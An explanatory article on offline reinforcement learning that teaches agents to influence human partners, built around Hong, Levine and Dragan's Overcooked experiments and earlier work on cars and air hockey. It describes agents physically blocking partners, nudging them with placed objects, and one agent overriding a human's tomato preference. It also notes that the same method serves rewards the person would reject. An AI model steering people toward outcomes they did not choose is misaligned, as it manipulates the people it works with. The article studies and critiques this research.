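# Offline reinforcement learning that influences human behaviour: steering people toward outcomes they would prefer

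## Background: learning from records, and how an agent's actions change what people do

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to choose actions that maximise a numerical score summed over time. In offline RL, the system learns from a fixed set of records, with no new interaction during training. Records of people working or talking with one another contain evidence about the task and about how one person's actions change what the other does next. A system trained on them can use that evidence to influence people, which means changing what they do, believe or want, compared with some stated baseline. This influence may lead to an outcome the person would welcome or to one that suits somebody else.

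Suppose two cooks share a kitchen. One is near the serving counter, carrying an onion to the stove. The other, who is further from the counter, sets a clean plate down beside her and walks away to start the next soup. She sees the plate, drops the onion and serves the soup that is ready, without being told to. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) describes a software agent that used a plate this way with human partners, although nobody in its training records had done so.

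Their kitchen comes from *Overcooked*, a commercial video game that Carroll, Shah and colleagues simplified into a test of coordination in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two chefs share a grid seen from above, and at each time step a chef can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery gives both players the same 20 points. Later versions add tomatoes. The floor plans make the game difficult. In one, each chef is better placed for a different job, and in another, neither can finish a soup alone. If both chefs try to enter the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024), so a chef can block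 a partner by standing in the right place. Researchers still use the game. In *CooT* (2025), participants played seven games with seven different agents in each of three layouts.

### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

RL describes the kitchen with four standard terms. The state is everything that matters about the present moment, here where both chefs stand, what they hold and what is in the pots. An action is one of the six moves. The reward is the score the learner receives for each step, here 20 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. Whoever sets the reward decides what counts as improvement. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

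Points that come sooner usually count for more. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a soup delivered ten steps from now is worth about 18.1 points today, and one delivered a hundred steps from now about 7.3. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in the present state *s* and follows its policy π afterwards:

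$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right]$$

The sum has a convenient property. The Q-value of one step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the expected Q-value of the next:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

A learner can therefore work from single recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. Credit for a delivery passes back from the serving counter to the dish, then to the pot, and then to a plate that somebody put down long before. Putting the plate down earned no reward at the time, so its Q-value comes entirely from later rewards.

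### Learning by trial, learning from records, and copying

In standard online RL, the agent acts, observes what follows, updates its policy, and repeats. In offline RL, the learner works only from a fixed set of recorded steps, often produced by people, and has to find the best policy it can before anyone uses that policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), gives medicine as an example where little else is possible. Clinicians would hesitate to treat a patient with a fully trained policy and would not use a half-trained one, but hospitals already hold records of past patients and what their doctors did. Similarly, practising conversation with live people is too expensive at the scale that training needs, but many businesses could record the conversations their staff already have.

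The simplest way to use such records is behaviour cloning, which trains a system to copy the actions in them. This is an ordinary classification problem in which the system predicts which of the six moves the person made in a given state. The clone copies people's mistakes too. Its own errors can also compound, even when every recorded action is perfect. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε in the situations it trained on. One slip can lead to a situation that no record covers, where its training gives no reason to expect it to do well, and it may go on erring until the episode ends. Levine and colleagues cite a proof that, leaving aside a constant, the best available guarantee on the number of mistakes over *H* steps is *H*²ε. If the clone could practise and receive correct answers for the situations it reached, the guarantee would improve to *H*ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand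 over 400 steps, the bound would fall from 160 mistakes to 0.4.

Unlike cloning, offline RL is meant to find a policy better than any in the records, which requires estimating what would have happened if the cook had acted differently. This exposes it to distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations and actions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The clone's drift is one form of distribution shift. In offline RL, the mismatch also causes errors during training.

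To update the Q-value of a recorded step, the learner adds the recorded reward to the discounted Q-value of the next action. It takes that next action from its own current policy, which may differ from what the person did. If no cook ever took that action in that state, the records don't determine its value, and the neural network's estimate may be too low or too high. A policy that always seeks the highest Q-value will select actions whose values are too high, and the error then spreads to the values of earlier steps. An online agent would try the action, receive no reward, and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't make that correction. Levine and colleagues show an example with a simulated running robot, in which performance rose early in training and then dropped sharply. Adding more records did not generally prevent the drop, so the problem was not simply a lack of data.

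Most remedies either hold the policy close to the recorded actions or, like conservative Q-learning (CQL), lower the Q-values of actions the records do not support. If the people in the records played badly, a policy held close to their actions will play badly too. No remedy helps if the records never reach the rewarding situations. In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a set of records that would guarantee learning a near-optimal policy from it.

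### The other person as part of the environment

None of this machinery mentions influence, and it does not need to. From the agent's side, the next state depends on the rules of the game and on what the other cook does. Write *a* for the agent's action and *a*<sub>H</sub> for the human's, T for the rules of the game and π<sub>H</sub> for the human's way of choosing. The environment that the agent faces is then

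$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a_H}\pi_H(a_H\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,a_H)$$

*P* includes the person's habits as well as the facts about pots and counters. Carroll and colleagues built a model of a human player into the game and trained an agent in the resulting environment, treating the human's choices as part of the dynamics. The agent influences the human by changing the state. If it puts a plate on the counter, the plate is part of the next state, and the human's choice depends on that state.

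In an invented example, a partner serves the soup within ten steps 60% of the time when a plate is at her elbow, and 10% of the time when it is on a far counter. Otherwise, the agent serves the soup itself after 40 steps, when it is worth about 13.4 points. Counting only this soup, putting the plate near her has a Q-value of about 16.2 and putting it on the far counter about 13.9, so the agent puts it near her. The agent can learn this from records of people picking up plates, without a theory of why they do.

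The same arithmetic works for any reward, including one the partner would reject. It also leaves out how the change came about, so a partner who picks up a plate because it is handy and a partner who gives up on the onions because someone keeps standing in front of them are both just transitions that lead to points. The mathematics therefore doesn't define where help ends and manipulation begins. The formula also assumes that the human's choice depends only on what is visible in the kitchen. But people also act on plans, and the agent has to infer a partner's current plan or way of playing, which the literature calls her latent strategy.

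### Why people do less well than they could

Steering a partner towards a better result makes sense only if she would otherwise do worse. Her behaviour is suboptimal when she could earn more under a stated reward. Hong and colleagues attribute suboptimal behaviour to missing information, bias and poor coordination.

A cook may lack information that affects the score, for instance that customers will pay double for tomato soup. A cook acting from habit or bias may know the facts and still do what comes easily. Hong and colleagues imagine someone who starts chopping tomatoes because they are nearby, although the meal would be ready sooner if she plated the main course and left the salad to the robot. Cooks who know the task and have no bias can still coordinate poorly, because each misjudges what the other is about to do. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the human is heading for a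 plate. The agent expects her to turn back for an onion, as the best joint plan requires, so it heads for a plate too.

Each cause calls for different help. A single sentence could supply missing information but would do little to change a habit. If the problem is poor coordination, the agent may do best to make its own behaviour easier to predict. The records seldom show which cause was at work, and what looks like a mistake in them may not be one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) points out that a player who takes only tomatoes may simply dislike onions. In its example, an agent that had trained with a pool of artificial partners ignored a human's tomato plan and added onions, producing mixed soups that nobody had ordered. The human's preference was suboptimal by the game's score, but an agent that overrode it would hardly be helping that person.

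### Influence research before 2023

Early work on influence assumed these problems away. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from a complaint about self-driving cars, which predicted where other drivers would go and then kept out of their way, and so drove timidly. Their car planned on the basis that its own movements would change what other drivers did. The method has two layers, which a poster by Sadigh and colleagues sets out in symbols. For any course of action *u*<sub>R</sub> that the car considers from the situation *x*, the human's response is the one that maximises the human's own reward:

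$$u_H^{*}(x,u_R)\approx\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x,u_R,u_H)$$

The car then picks the *u*<sub>R</sub> that scores best for itself, given that response. The researchers estimated the human reward R<sub>H</sub> by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people seem to be aiming for from what they do. Although nobody programmed the car to signal, it merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up a little at a junction so that the other driver would go first. A user study suggested that real people responded as intended.

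The assumption fits driving fairly well, since nearly everyone brakes when a car pulls in ahead. But *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that this game-like planning was making cars more aggressive, and that people are not perfectly rational and react to the aggression. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption to a "noisily" optimal driver, who is less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose. This accounts for random slips, but not for a cook who makes the same mistake every time because nobody told her that tomatoes are better than onions. A modeller could fit her a reward that values the two equally, and it would predict her behaviour well until she found out.

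Wrongly assuming that the other player plays perfectly does no harm in competition, but it does in cooperation. Carroll and colleagues give a two-move example of each. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a joint payoff of 8, but its partner takes the wrong branch and they share the game's lowest payoff, 1 point.

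The other line of work dropped the assumption of good play and learned about the partner from experience. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced LILI, short for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. LILI represents the partner's strategy as a short list of hidden numbers that stay fixed during one encounter and may change before the next, partly in response to what the agent did. One network uses the last encounter to predict the partner's next strategy. A second network checks that prediction by using it to reconstruct the next encounter's events and rewards. The agent's policy takes the predicted strategy as an input. Training maximises reward across many encounters, so the agent can benefit from accepting less reward now if that leads the partner to adopt a strategy that earns the agent more later.

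The main test of LILI was air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from the spot where the agent had last blocked. An agent moving at random blocked 18% of shots, one trained with ordinary RL blocked 44%, and LILI blocked 91%. The agent also received a bonus for blocks on the left. A version of LILI that ignored its effect on later encounters faced shots spread evenly over left, middle and right, while full LILI drew 41% of them to the left. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so no policy could have drawn more than half the shots to the left.

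This is clear evidence of influence over a robot that follows one simple rule, but the evidence about people is much thinner. Xie and colleagues tested the version without influence against one expert human, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for ordinary RL. They had meant to test the full method on people too, but its policy was too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of the paddle, and it failed when humans shot imperfectly. Pandemic limits on laboratory access had already ruled out a larger planned user study. Hong and colleagues add that LILI needs live interaction to train, and that it accounts for changes in a partner's strategy only between encounters, whereas people also change strategy during them.

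Training such a method directly on people would meet the first of those needs, but an agent that learns by trial has to try many ways of influencing its partners, most of them bad, and the partners bear the consequences. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* mentions wasted hours and, in a real kitchen, the danger of knives. Researchers usually use a simulated person instead. They have managed that for a simple game in which players entrust each other with money, but a hand-written simulator of a cook would need a rule for every bias that real cooks have, which Hong and colleagues consider impractical. Learned simulators also have faults. Carroll and colleagues trained theirs by behaviour cloning on about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and the simulated humans sometimes got stuck repeating one move until a special rule freed them. In most kitchens,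 agents trained against these models still did better with real people than agents that had only practised with other agents. But a planner that relied on an inaccurate model could do much worse than one that ignored human data.

An agent can learn from records of people interacting with each other without risky trials or a simulated person. Two people who cook together are already fairly competent, so it also takes fewer records to show successful cooperation than if one of them were an untrained machine. But the people in these records were mostly just making soup, and few were trying to change what their partner did.

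## Learning a way to influence people that the records never show

An agent can learn a strategy that nobody in its records used by joining parts of different recorded episodes, which is called stitching. In one game, a cook puts a plate on a counter and walks off. In another, a cook standing near a plate picks it up and serves the soup. Hong and colleagues use stitching to explain how their agent learned to leave a plate beside its partner.

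The researchers first recorded pairs of people cooking together under different instructions. They then replaced the rewards in the records with those of a new task and trained a policy on the modified records with conservative Q-learning (CQL). Finally, they had the policy cook with people who did not know the new task's rules. No step of this procedure refers to influence, and the researchers think other offline RL methods could replace CQL.

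### Varied play and new rewards

In 20 of the 25 recorded games, two people made as much soup as they could. In the other five, one player also had a side task of moving ingredients to the counters for a small extra reward. The partner did not know about this task and could not predict what the first player would do, so the pair coordinated badly. Each game lasted 1,200 steps, for a total of 30,000 recorded steps.

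Hong and colleagues wanted some bad play in their data because people who know the simple rules of *Overcooked* mostly choose sensible jobs, so ordinary games contain few unusual moves to learn from. They argue that large collections of real records would be varied anyway, because people who are new to a task often act without a clear strategy.

The players in the records were playing for different rewards from those the agent would later receive. In the human-deliver task, a soup earns 40 points instead of 20 if the human partner carries it to the serving counter. In the tomato-bonus task, a soup earns 40 if it contains tomatoes and no onions. The researchers therefore relabelled the records, replacing each step's stored reward with what that step would have earned under the new rules.

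| Recorded step | Reward when recorded | Human-deliver | Tomato-bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner delivers onion soup | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| The partner delivers soup made only of tomatoes | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| The player in the agent's role delivers onion soup | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The player in the agent's role puts an onion on a counter, in a side-task game | small bonus | 0 | 0 |

Relabelling lets a designer use one set of games for several tasks, but only if the records contain whatever the new reward depends on. A designer could not relabel these games to reward the partner's enjoyment, because positions and moves do not show whether she enjoyed herself. Relabelling also does not change how the partner behaved. She carried the soup for the usual 20 points, without knowing that it would later be relabelled as worth 40. Here that helps, because the agent's future partners will not know about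 the bonus either.

Hong and colleagues describe the new objective as unseen. It was new to the people in the records, but the agent trained on its rewards. The experiment therefore tested whether an agent could learn a good policy for a known objective from games that people had played for a different one.

### The CQL objective

To keep offline Q-learning from overvaluing moves that nobody made, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the quantity that the learner minimises, which took about 20 extra lines of code. In the version that Hong and colleagues used, training round *k* + 1 produces the estimate

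$$\hat{Q}^{k+1}=\arg\min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-\hat{\mathcal{B}}^{\hat{\pi}_k}\hat{Q}^{k}(s,a)\right)^2\right]+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

where *D* is the set of records, π̂<sub>k</sub> is the current policy and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

The first term is the squared prediction error of ordinary Q-learning. The learner compares its Q-value for a recorded step with a target, written as 𝓑̂Q̂. The target is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next move. The hat on 𝓑 marks it as an estimate, because a record contains only the one state that followed, so the learner can't average over all the states that might have followed.

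The rest of the formula is the penalty. The term with the logarithm is a soft maximum, which is close to the largest Q-value in a state. If one of the six moves has a Q-value of 10 and the other five have 0, the soft maximum is 10.0002. Since the learner minimises the whole formula, this term pushes Q-values down, especially the highest. The last term has a minus sign, so it pushes up the Q-values of moves that people made.

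To see how the two pushes combine, suppose a state allows only two moves, left and right. People always went left, which has a Q-value of 3, and the network has given going right a Q-value of 5. Each move's share is *e* to the power of its Q-value, divided by the total for both moves, so going right has a share of 88%. The penalty lowers the Q-value of any move whose share is larger than the fraction of times people chose it and raises the Q-value of any move whose share is smaller. It therefore lowers the Q-value of going right and raises that of going left. If the Q-value of going left rises above what its recorded rewards justify, the prediction error grows and pulls it back. The records contain no step to the right, so the prediction error does not stop its Q-value from falling.

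Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, CQL does not overestimate how well its policy will do. This holds on average over the policy's moves, but single Q-values can still be too high. Leaving out the last term extends the guarantee to every Q-value, but Levine and colleagues warn that the estimates then tend to be far too low. The α required depends on the number of examples of each move, because the sampling error shrinks with the square root of that number.

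### Stitching two records together

This invented version of the human-deliver task uses a discount factor of 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple, although Hong and colleagues used 0.99. Record A shows a player setting a plate down near the partner and ends before anyone earns points. Record B, from another game, begins with a plate already near the partner, who picks it up in one step and serves the soup in the next, for 40 points. Alternatively, the agent could plate and serve the soup itself and earn 20 points at once.

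Leave the penalty aside for the moment. The last step of record B, with the delivery, has a Q-value of 40. The step before it, in which the partner picks up the plate, has a Q-value of 0.9 × 40 = 36. Record A stops in the state where record B begins, so setting the plate down has a Q-value of 0.9 × 36 = 32.4. That is more than 20, and the agent puts the plate down. (Each Q-value belongs to the agent's own move at that moment. The partner's move is part of what happens next.)

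The game in record A scored nothing, so a method that copied only the best-scoring games would discard it. Q-learning can use it, because the record only has to show how to get a plate onto that counter.

The two records can be joined only if the network treats the end of one and the start of the other as the same state. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the network received 64 hand-made features, mostly the positions, relative to the agent, of the other player and objects such as the nearest plate and the pot. These features leave out who put the plate there and why, so a plate left by mistake looks the same to the network as one left on purpose. Joining the records is sound only if the partner reacts to both plates in the same way.

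Singh, Yu and colleagues (2020) had already used CQL this way for robot arms in *COG*. They had records of a robot taking an object out of an open drawer, and older records of a robot opening drawers and moving objects. They gave every step of the older records a reward of zero and trained on both sets together. When the drawer was closed, the trained robot opened it and took the object out, although no record showed a robot doing both. Their hardest task chained four skills, with a reward only at the end. The method needs some overlap between the two sets. If no chain of recorded steps leads from a state to the reward, the state's value is zero, or an arbitrary number if training never covered it.

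Kumar and colleagues tested stitching in mazes that a simulated walking robot could cross only by combining parts of poor recorded routes. In the medium-sized mazes, CQL scored 61 and 54 on two sets of records, and behaviour cloning scored 0 on both. Stitching worked less well over the longer routes of the large mazes, where CQL scored 16 and 15 and cloning again scored 0.

In these tests, joining one record to another depended on physical events. A drawer opens whenever the robot pulls it the right way, but a human partner may see the plate and keep working with the onions.

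### When the partner ignores the plate

Suppose the partner takes the plate with probability *p*, and the pair earn nothing if she doesn't. Putting the plate down is then worth 32.4*p* on average, which is more than 20 only if *p* is above about 0.62. The agent has to estimate *p* from the records. If five records show a plate near a partner and she took it in four of them, the agent estimates *p* as 0.8, calculates that putting the plate down is worth 25.9, and does so. If the true probability is 0.5, putting the plate down is worth 16.2, and the agent earns on average 3.8 points less than it would by serving the soup itself.

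Such a mistake is plausible. With a true probability of 0.5, four or more successes in five records happen about 19% of the time. The agent also compares many possible moves and picks the one that looks best, which favours lucky samples. With ten separate ways of prompting the partner, each with a true probability of 0.5 and five records, there would be an 87% chance that at least one looked better than serving the soup. With 100 records of a single prompt, the chance of this error falls to about 1%.

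The relevant moves in the kitchen were rare almost by definition. Hong and colleagues mention people who picked up a plate by mistake and then put it on a counter. Even 30,000 steps may contain few such mistakes in any one situation.

CQL offers only indirect protection, because its penalty depends on how often people in the agent's role made a move, not on how reliably partners responded. A larger α can make up for sampling error, but it also makes the agent avoid unusual moves, including good ones. In the idealised analysis by Kumar and colleagues, if people made a move a fraction *f* of the time in some state, a policy that always makes it there incurs a penalty of α(1/*f* − 1). If people set the plate down one time in 20, the penalty is 19α. With α at 1, this outweighs the plate's 12.4-point advantage over serving the soup, and the agent never discovers the strategy. With α at 0.5, the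 penalty is 9.5 and the plate still scores higher. Whoever sets α must therefore weigh the risk of missing strategies that people seldom used against the risk of relying on a few lucky examples.

### The first experiment

Hong and colleagues used two kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different job, and in Forced Coordination, neither can finish a soup alone. Ten people served as partners. For each kitchen and method, the researchers collected 30 games of 400 steps, an average of three games per person.

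The researchers compared offline RL with three other methods. Behaviour cloning copied all the recorded play, while filtered cloning copied only the ten games with the highest reward. Fictitious Co-Play, from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), uses no records of people. It trains a pool of artificial cooks by having them practise with one another, then trains a single agent to cook as well as possible with all of them.

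Offline RL did best. Science News reports that it averaged 220 points on the human-deliver task, about 50% more than the best comparison methods (roughly 147), and 165 on the tomato-bonus task, about double the best alternatives (roughly 82). Hong and colleagues' chart shows the scores as bars without values, so the exact figures depend on the magazine's account. The lead on either task was small, about two double-value soups in a game of 400 steps. An average over 30 games can establish a gap of that size, but only ten people played them, and people differ in how readily they respond to a prompt.

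Weak alternatives explain some of the gap. Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so relabelling the records does not change it, and the cloned agent could not know that tomatoes had doubled in value. Filtered cloning uses rewards only to choose which games to copy. These comparisons show that offline RL can turn a new reward into a new policy, which is useful but is not the same as influence. Isolating influence would require a comparison with an agent that knows the new reward but ignores its own effect on the partner. Xie and colleagues had made that kind of comparison in air hockey.

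Fictitious Co-Play does learn from a reward, but its pool of artificial partners can lack the kind of partner the agent later meets. The agent that spoiled a human's tomato soup in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* had trained this way. Tomato soup took many extra moves in that kitchen, so every cook in the pool made onion soup, and the agent never practised with a partner who preferred tomatoes. In the tomato-bonus task, if the pool trains on the new score, its cooks learn that tomatoes earn double points. The agent then practises only with well-informed partners and has little reason to learn how to steer an uninformed one.

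A human benchmark would make the scores easier to judge. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which also uses *Overcooked*, includes scores for a person cooking alone and for a person paired with an expert. The pairs with an expert averaged 3.25, and only one of the agents did better. A similar benchmark for the human-deliver task would pair a person who knows about the bonus with one who doesn't.

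The partners' choices were also fairly simple. They could take the plate or leave it, and use tomatoes or onions. *NestRL* (2026) uses a harder version of *Overcooked* with six ingredients and three recipes, where the pair must agree on a recipe before they can divide the work. An agent there would have to get its partner to switch from one whole plan to another, and putting a plate in the right place may not be enough to do that.

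Still, the offline RL agent beat all three alternatives without practising on people or using a simulated person. Rohan Paleja, a computer scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory who was not involved in the work, told Science News that this makes the approach usable for many real problems for which there are no accurate simulated humans.

### Whether the records were free of influence

Hong and colleagues state that none of the recorded play shows a player effectively influencing a partner. They checked the records for the plate strategy and did not find it, and Science News also reports that they found nobody passing a plate to a partner in this way. There is no reason to doubt the claim if it is about the whole sequence.

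The records must have contained some influence, because the agent learned that a partner will pick up a nearby plate, and it could only have learned this from people who did so. The kitchens also encouraged people to hand things over, and in Forced Coordination, passing things across a counter is part of ordinary play. The claim that the agent learned a new way to influence people is more convincing for Asymmetric Advantages, where a player can manage without help and where the plate example took place.

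The side task matters even more. In five of the 25 games, the researchers paid one player to move ingredients to the counters, with a partner who did not know why. The agent later found a similar strategy of putting an object on a counter for a partner who does not know why. Nobody paid the players to pass plates, and the agent still had to work out which object to leave, where and when. But the games included examples of the unusual half of the strategy, putting objects on counters, and of how an uninformed partner reacts to them.

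The method needs some such variety in its data, and the researchers say so openly. They also list as a limitation that people in real applications play badly without anyone changing their rewards. It is still unclear whether ordinary records contain the right kind of variety. A company's records of sales calls will include plenty of clumsy conversations, but if no salesperson ever tried a certain approach, even by accident, offline RL has nothing to stitch together. Training the agent again without the five side-task games would show how much of the strategy depended on them.

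Adding more bad play might not help. Kumar and colleagues found that CQL has its largest advantage on mixed records. On a mixture of random and expert records from a simulated walking robot, it scored 91 and cloning scored less than 1. But in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's score on two such mixtures fell as the share of random play rose. A designer who adds side tasks to produce rare moves also reduces the share of competent play, which shows where those moves can lead.

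### Whether the partners changed what they did

A higher score could also mean that the agent simply did its own part of the work better. Hong and colleagues raise this possibility, and the totals don't rule it out. On the human-deliver task, eleven soups served by the agent would score 220, and so would five or six served by the partner. The best alternative's estimated 147 points correspond to about seven soups served by the agent. If the partner had served half of those soups, the score would have risen to 220 without any extra cooking. The tomato-bonus score is also ambiguous. The pair could double their points by making the same number of soups with tomatoes instead of onions, and the total doesn't show whether the partner switched or the agent filled the pot with tomatoes itself.

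The researchers' most direct evidence is the game in which the partner dropped her onion to take the plate. She changed her mind halfway through a job, just after the plate arrived, which is hard to explain by the agent's own efficiency. However, the researchers picked this one game as an illustration, so it shows that the strategy can work on a person, but not how often it did.

The other evidence is that pairs with the offline RL agent earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. The agent's policy does not change during a game, so the agent wasn't learning anything new about its partner. The rise must come from the partner or from the state of the kitchen.

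Starting with empty pots could account for a good part of the rise in score, because the players earn nothing until they have cooked and served their first soup. If the first soup arrives at step 50 and another follows every 25 steps, the pair deliver three soups in the first 100 steps and four in the last 100. Their score rises by a third, although neither player changes how they play.

People also learn the layout of a new kitchen and adapt to their partner as they play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* names adaptation to partners as one reason human play in *Overcooked* is hard to predict. A person might therefore improve over 400 steps with any reasonably competent agent. Hong and colleagues compare early and late steps only for the offline RL agent, so the comparison can't show whether people improved more with that agent than with a clone. Reporting the same figures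 for all four methods, counted from after the first delivery, would separate influence from the slow start and ordinary practice.

Stefanos Nikolaidis, who directs a robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California and had no part in the work, told Science News that he wished for better documentation of the behaviour in the training data and of exactly how the method changed what people did to improve the scores. A log of each game's states and moves would provide much of this. Researchers could use it to see how many soups the partner carried, who put the tomatoes in the pot, and how often a partner picked up a plate within, say, ten steps of its being placed beside her. If partners of the offline RL agent picked up about the same share of these plates as partners of the cloned agent, but had many more plates within reach, that would be good evidence that the agent was influencing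 them in the way the stitching account describes.

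## Estimating a person's strategy and changing it over time

Leaving a plate beside a partner takes only a moment, but other kinds of influence take longer, and the agent has to recognise when to stop. In another of Hong and colleagues' kitchens, where soup made only of tomatoes scores double, their agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions. When the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work, because further blocking would have wasted time.

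A policy whose only input is the current state can't detect when that moment has come. Suppose the partner stands halfway between the onions and the tomatoes with nothing in her hands. She could be heading to either, but every position in the kitchen is the same in both cases, so the policy has to respond to them in the same way.

In an invented example, an agent gains 10 points by blocking a person who is heading for the onions and loses 4 by blocking her when she is heading for the tomatoes. Early in the game she heads for the onions half the time, so blocking gains 3 points on average. If blocking leads her to head for the tomatoes nine times out of ten, it then loses 2.6 points on average, but the policy keeps blocking because the state looks the same as before. An agent that knew where she was heading would block only when it helped, averaging 5 points early in the game and 1 point later.

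### A model with a hidden strategy

The missing information is the partner's latent strategy, which Hong and colleagues represent as a short list of numbers, *z*. It enters the model of the kitchen in two places:

$$s'\sim P(s'\mid s,a,z),\qquad z'\sim P^{z}(z'\mid s,a,z)$$

In the first expression, the next state depends on the present state *s*, the agent's move *a* and the partner's strategy *z*, which affects what she does. In the second, her next strategy depends on her present one and on the agent's move, so the agent can try to change her strategy as well as adapt to it.

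LILI, the air hockey method, used a similar model but held *z* fixed during each encounter, while Hong and colleagues let it change at every step. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the agent's actions change the other person's strategy for the worse. A self-driving car brakes to slow the driver behind it. She slows down the first time, but if she saw no reason for the braking, she drives around the car the next time they meet.

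### Inferring the strategy from recent moves

The agent never observes *z*, and nobody labelled the records with strategies. Hong and colleagues therefore trained two neural networks together. The encoder, *f*, takes the history *h* of the last few steps and produces a probability distribution over *z*. The decoder, *d*, uses a sample of *z* to predict what happens next. If the prediction is good, *z* must contain something useful about the partner. The training objective is

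$$\arg\max_{f,d}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,a,s',h\sim D}\left[\log d(s'\mid s,a,z)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{h\sim D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(z\mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\right)\right]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next state. The second is a penalty that keeps the estimates steady. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the encoder's estimate from the previous step. At the start of a game, when there is no earlier estimate, *p*<sub>0</sub> is a standard normal distribution.

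Suppose *z* is a single number and the encoder's uncertainty about it always has a variance of 1. The penalty for moving the estimate by *m* is then *m*²/2. A sudden jump of 2 incurs a penalty of 2, but the same change in four steps of 0.5 incurs only 0.5 in total. A jump is still worthwhile if it improves the prediction enough. If the old estimate gave what happened a probability of 5% and the new one gives it 80%, the first term rises by the logarithm of 16, about 2.8, which is more than the penalty. If the new estimate gives it only 20%, the gain is about 1.4, which is less than the penalty. The penalty therefore filters out odd moves that mean nothing, but it can also delay the recognition of a real change of mind.

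In their implementation, Hong and colleagues changed this objective and trained the decoder to predict the partner's next move. They did this because a partner's strategy in *Overcooked* has little effect on the next state, changing only where she is relative to the agent. The encoder summarises the last four states in eight numbers, and the decoder turns those numbers into probabilities for the six possible moves, without the state of the kitchen as an input.

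The network estimates something narrower than the word "strategy" suggests. Its input is the last four states, which can show which way someone is walking but not that she has made tomato soup twice in a row. The penalty ties neighbouring estimates together during training, but the encoder still uses only four states afterwards. It will therefore give the same estimate for a partner who has stopped using onions for good and one who is fetching a single tomato if their last four states match.

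The policy and the Q-function both take the estimate of *z* as an extra input, so Q(*s*, *a*) becomes Q(*s*, *a*, *z*), and training otherwise uses CQL as before. Suppose a recorded player blocks the onions, the partner turns round, and the pair later deliver tomato soup. The estimate of *z* changes after she turns, and Q-learning passes the value of the soup back through that change to the earlier blocking. Once the estimate indicates that she is heading for the tomatoes, returning to other work has a higher Q-value than continuing to block.

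The agent has no separate instruction to change its partner's strategy, and will adapt to it if that scores more. Other researchers aim only at adaptation. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an *Overcooked* agent that identifies what type of teammate it has and adjusts its own play accordingly, and its experiments include games with people. Both agents need to estimate the partner's strategy, but the adaptive one can score highly without changing it.

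### The second kitchen experiment

For this experiment, Hong and colleagues chose two kitchens in which players can get in each other's way, Open Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit. They recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps in each kitchen. One player knew about the tomato bonus, while the other knew only that she was missing some information.

These instructions gave the informed player a reason to try different ways of steering, and gave the partner a reason to watch for hints. The records therefore contain deliberate attempts at influence, which the first experiment's records were meant to lack. The second experiment tests whether the agent can use influence at the right time and adapt as the partner changes, not whether it can invent a way of influencing people. Hong and colleagues leave open whether one system could do both.

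They compared five methods, which differ mainly in what the policy knows about the partner.

| Method | Information about the partner | Separate training to model the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Current state only | None |
| Plain offline RL | Current state only | None |
| Memory offline RL | Recent states | None |
| Offline LILI | Strategy estimate, updated every few steps | Prediction, with no penalty for sudden changes |
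| Latent offline RL (the new method) | Strategy estimate from recent states | Prediction, with the steadiness penalty |

The ten people who had tested the first agents played 400-step games with these agents too. Latent offline RL scored highest, and memory offline RL also did much better than plain offline RL and cloning. Science News reports that inferring the partner's strategy raised scores by about 50% on average.

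The 50% figure compares the new method with plain offline RL, so it includes the benefits of both seeing recent states and using the encoder. Memory offline RL received the same information as the new method and achieved part of the gain without the encoder. The encoder's own contribution must therefore be less than 50%, although Hong and colleagues call it noticeable and say it surprised them.

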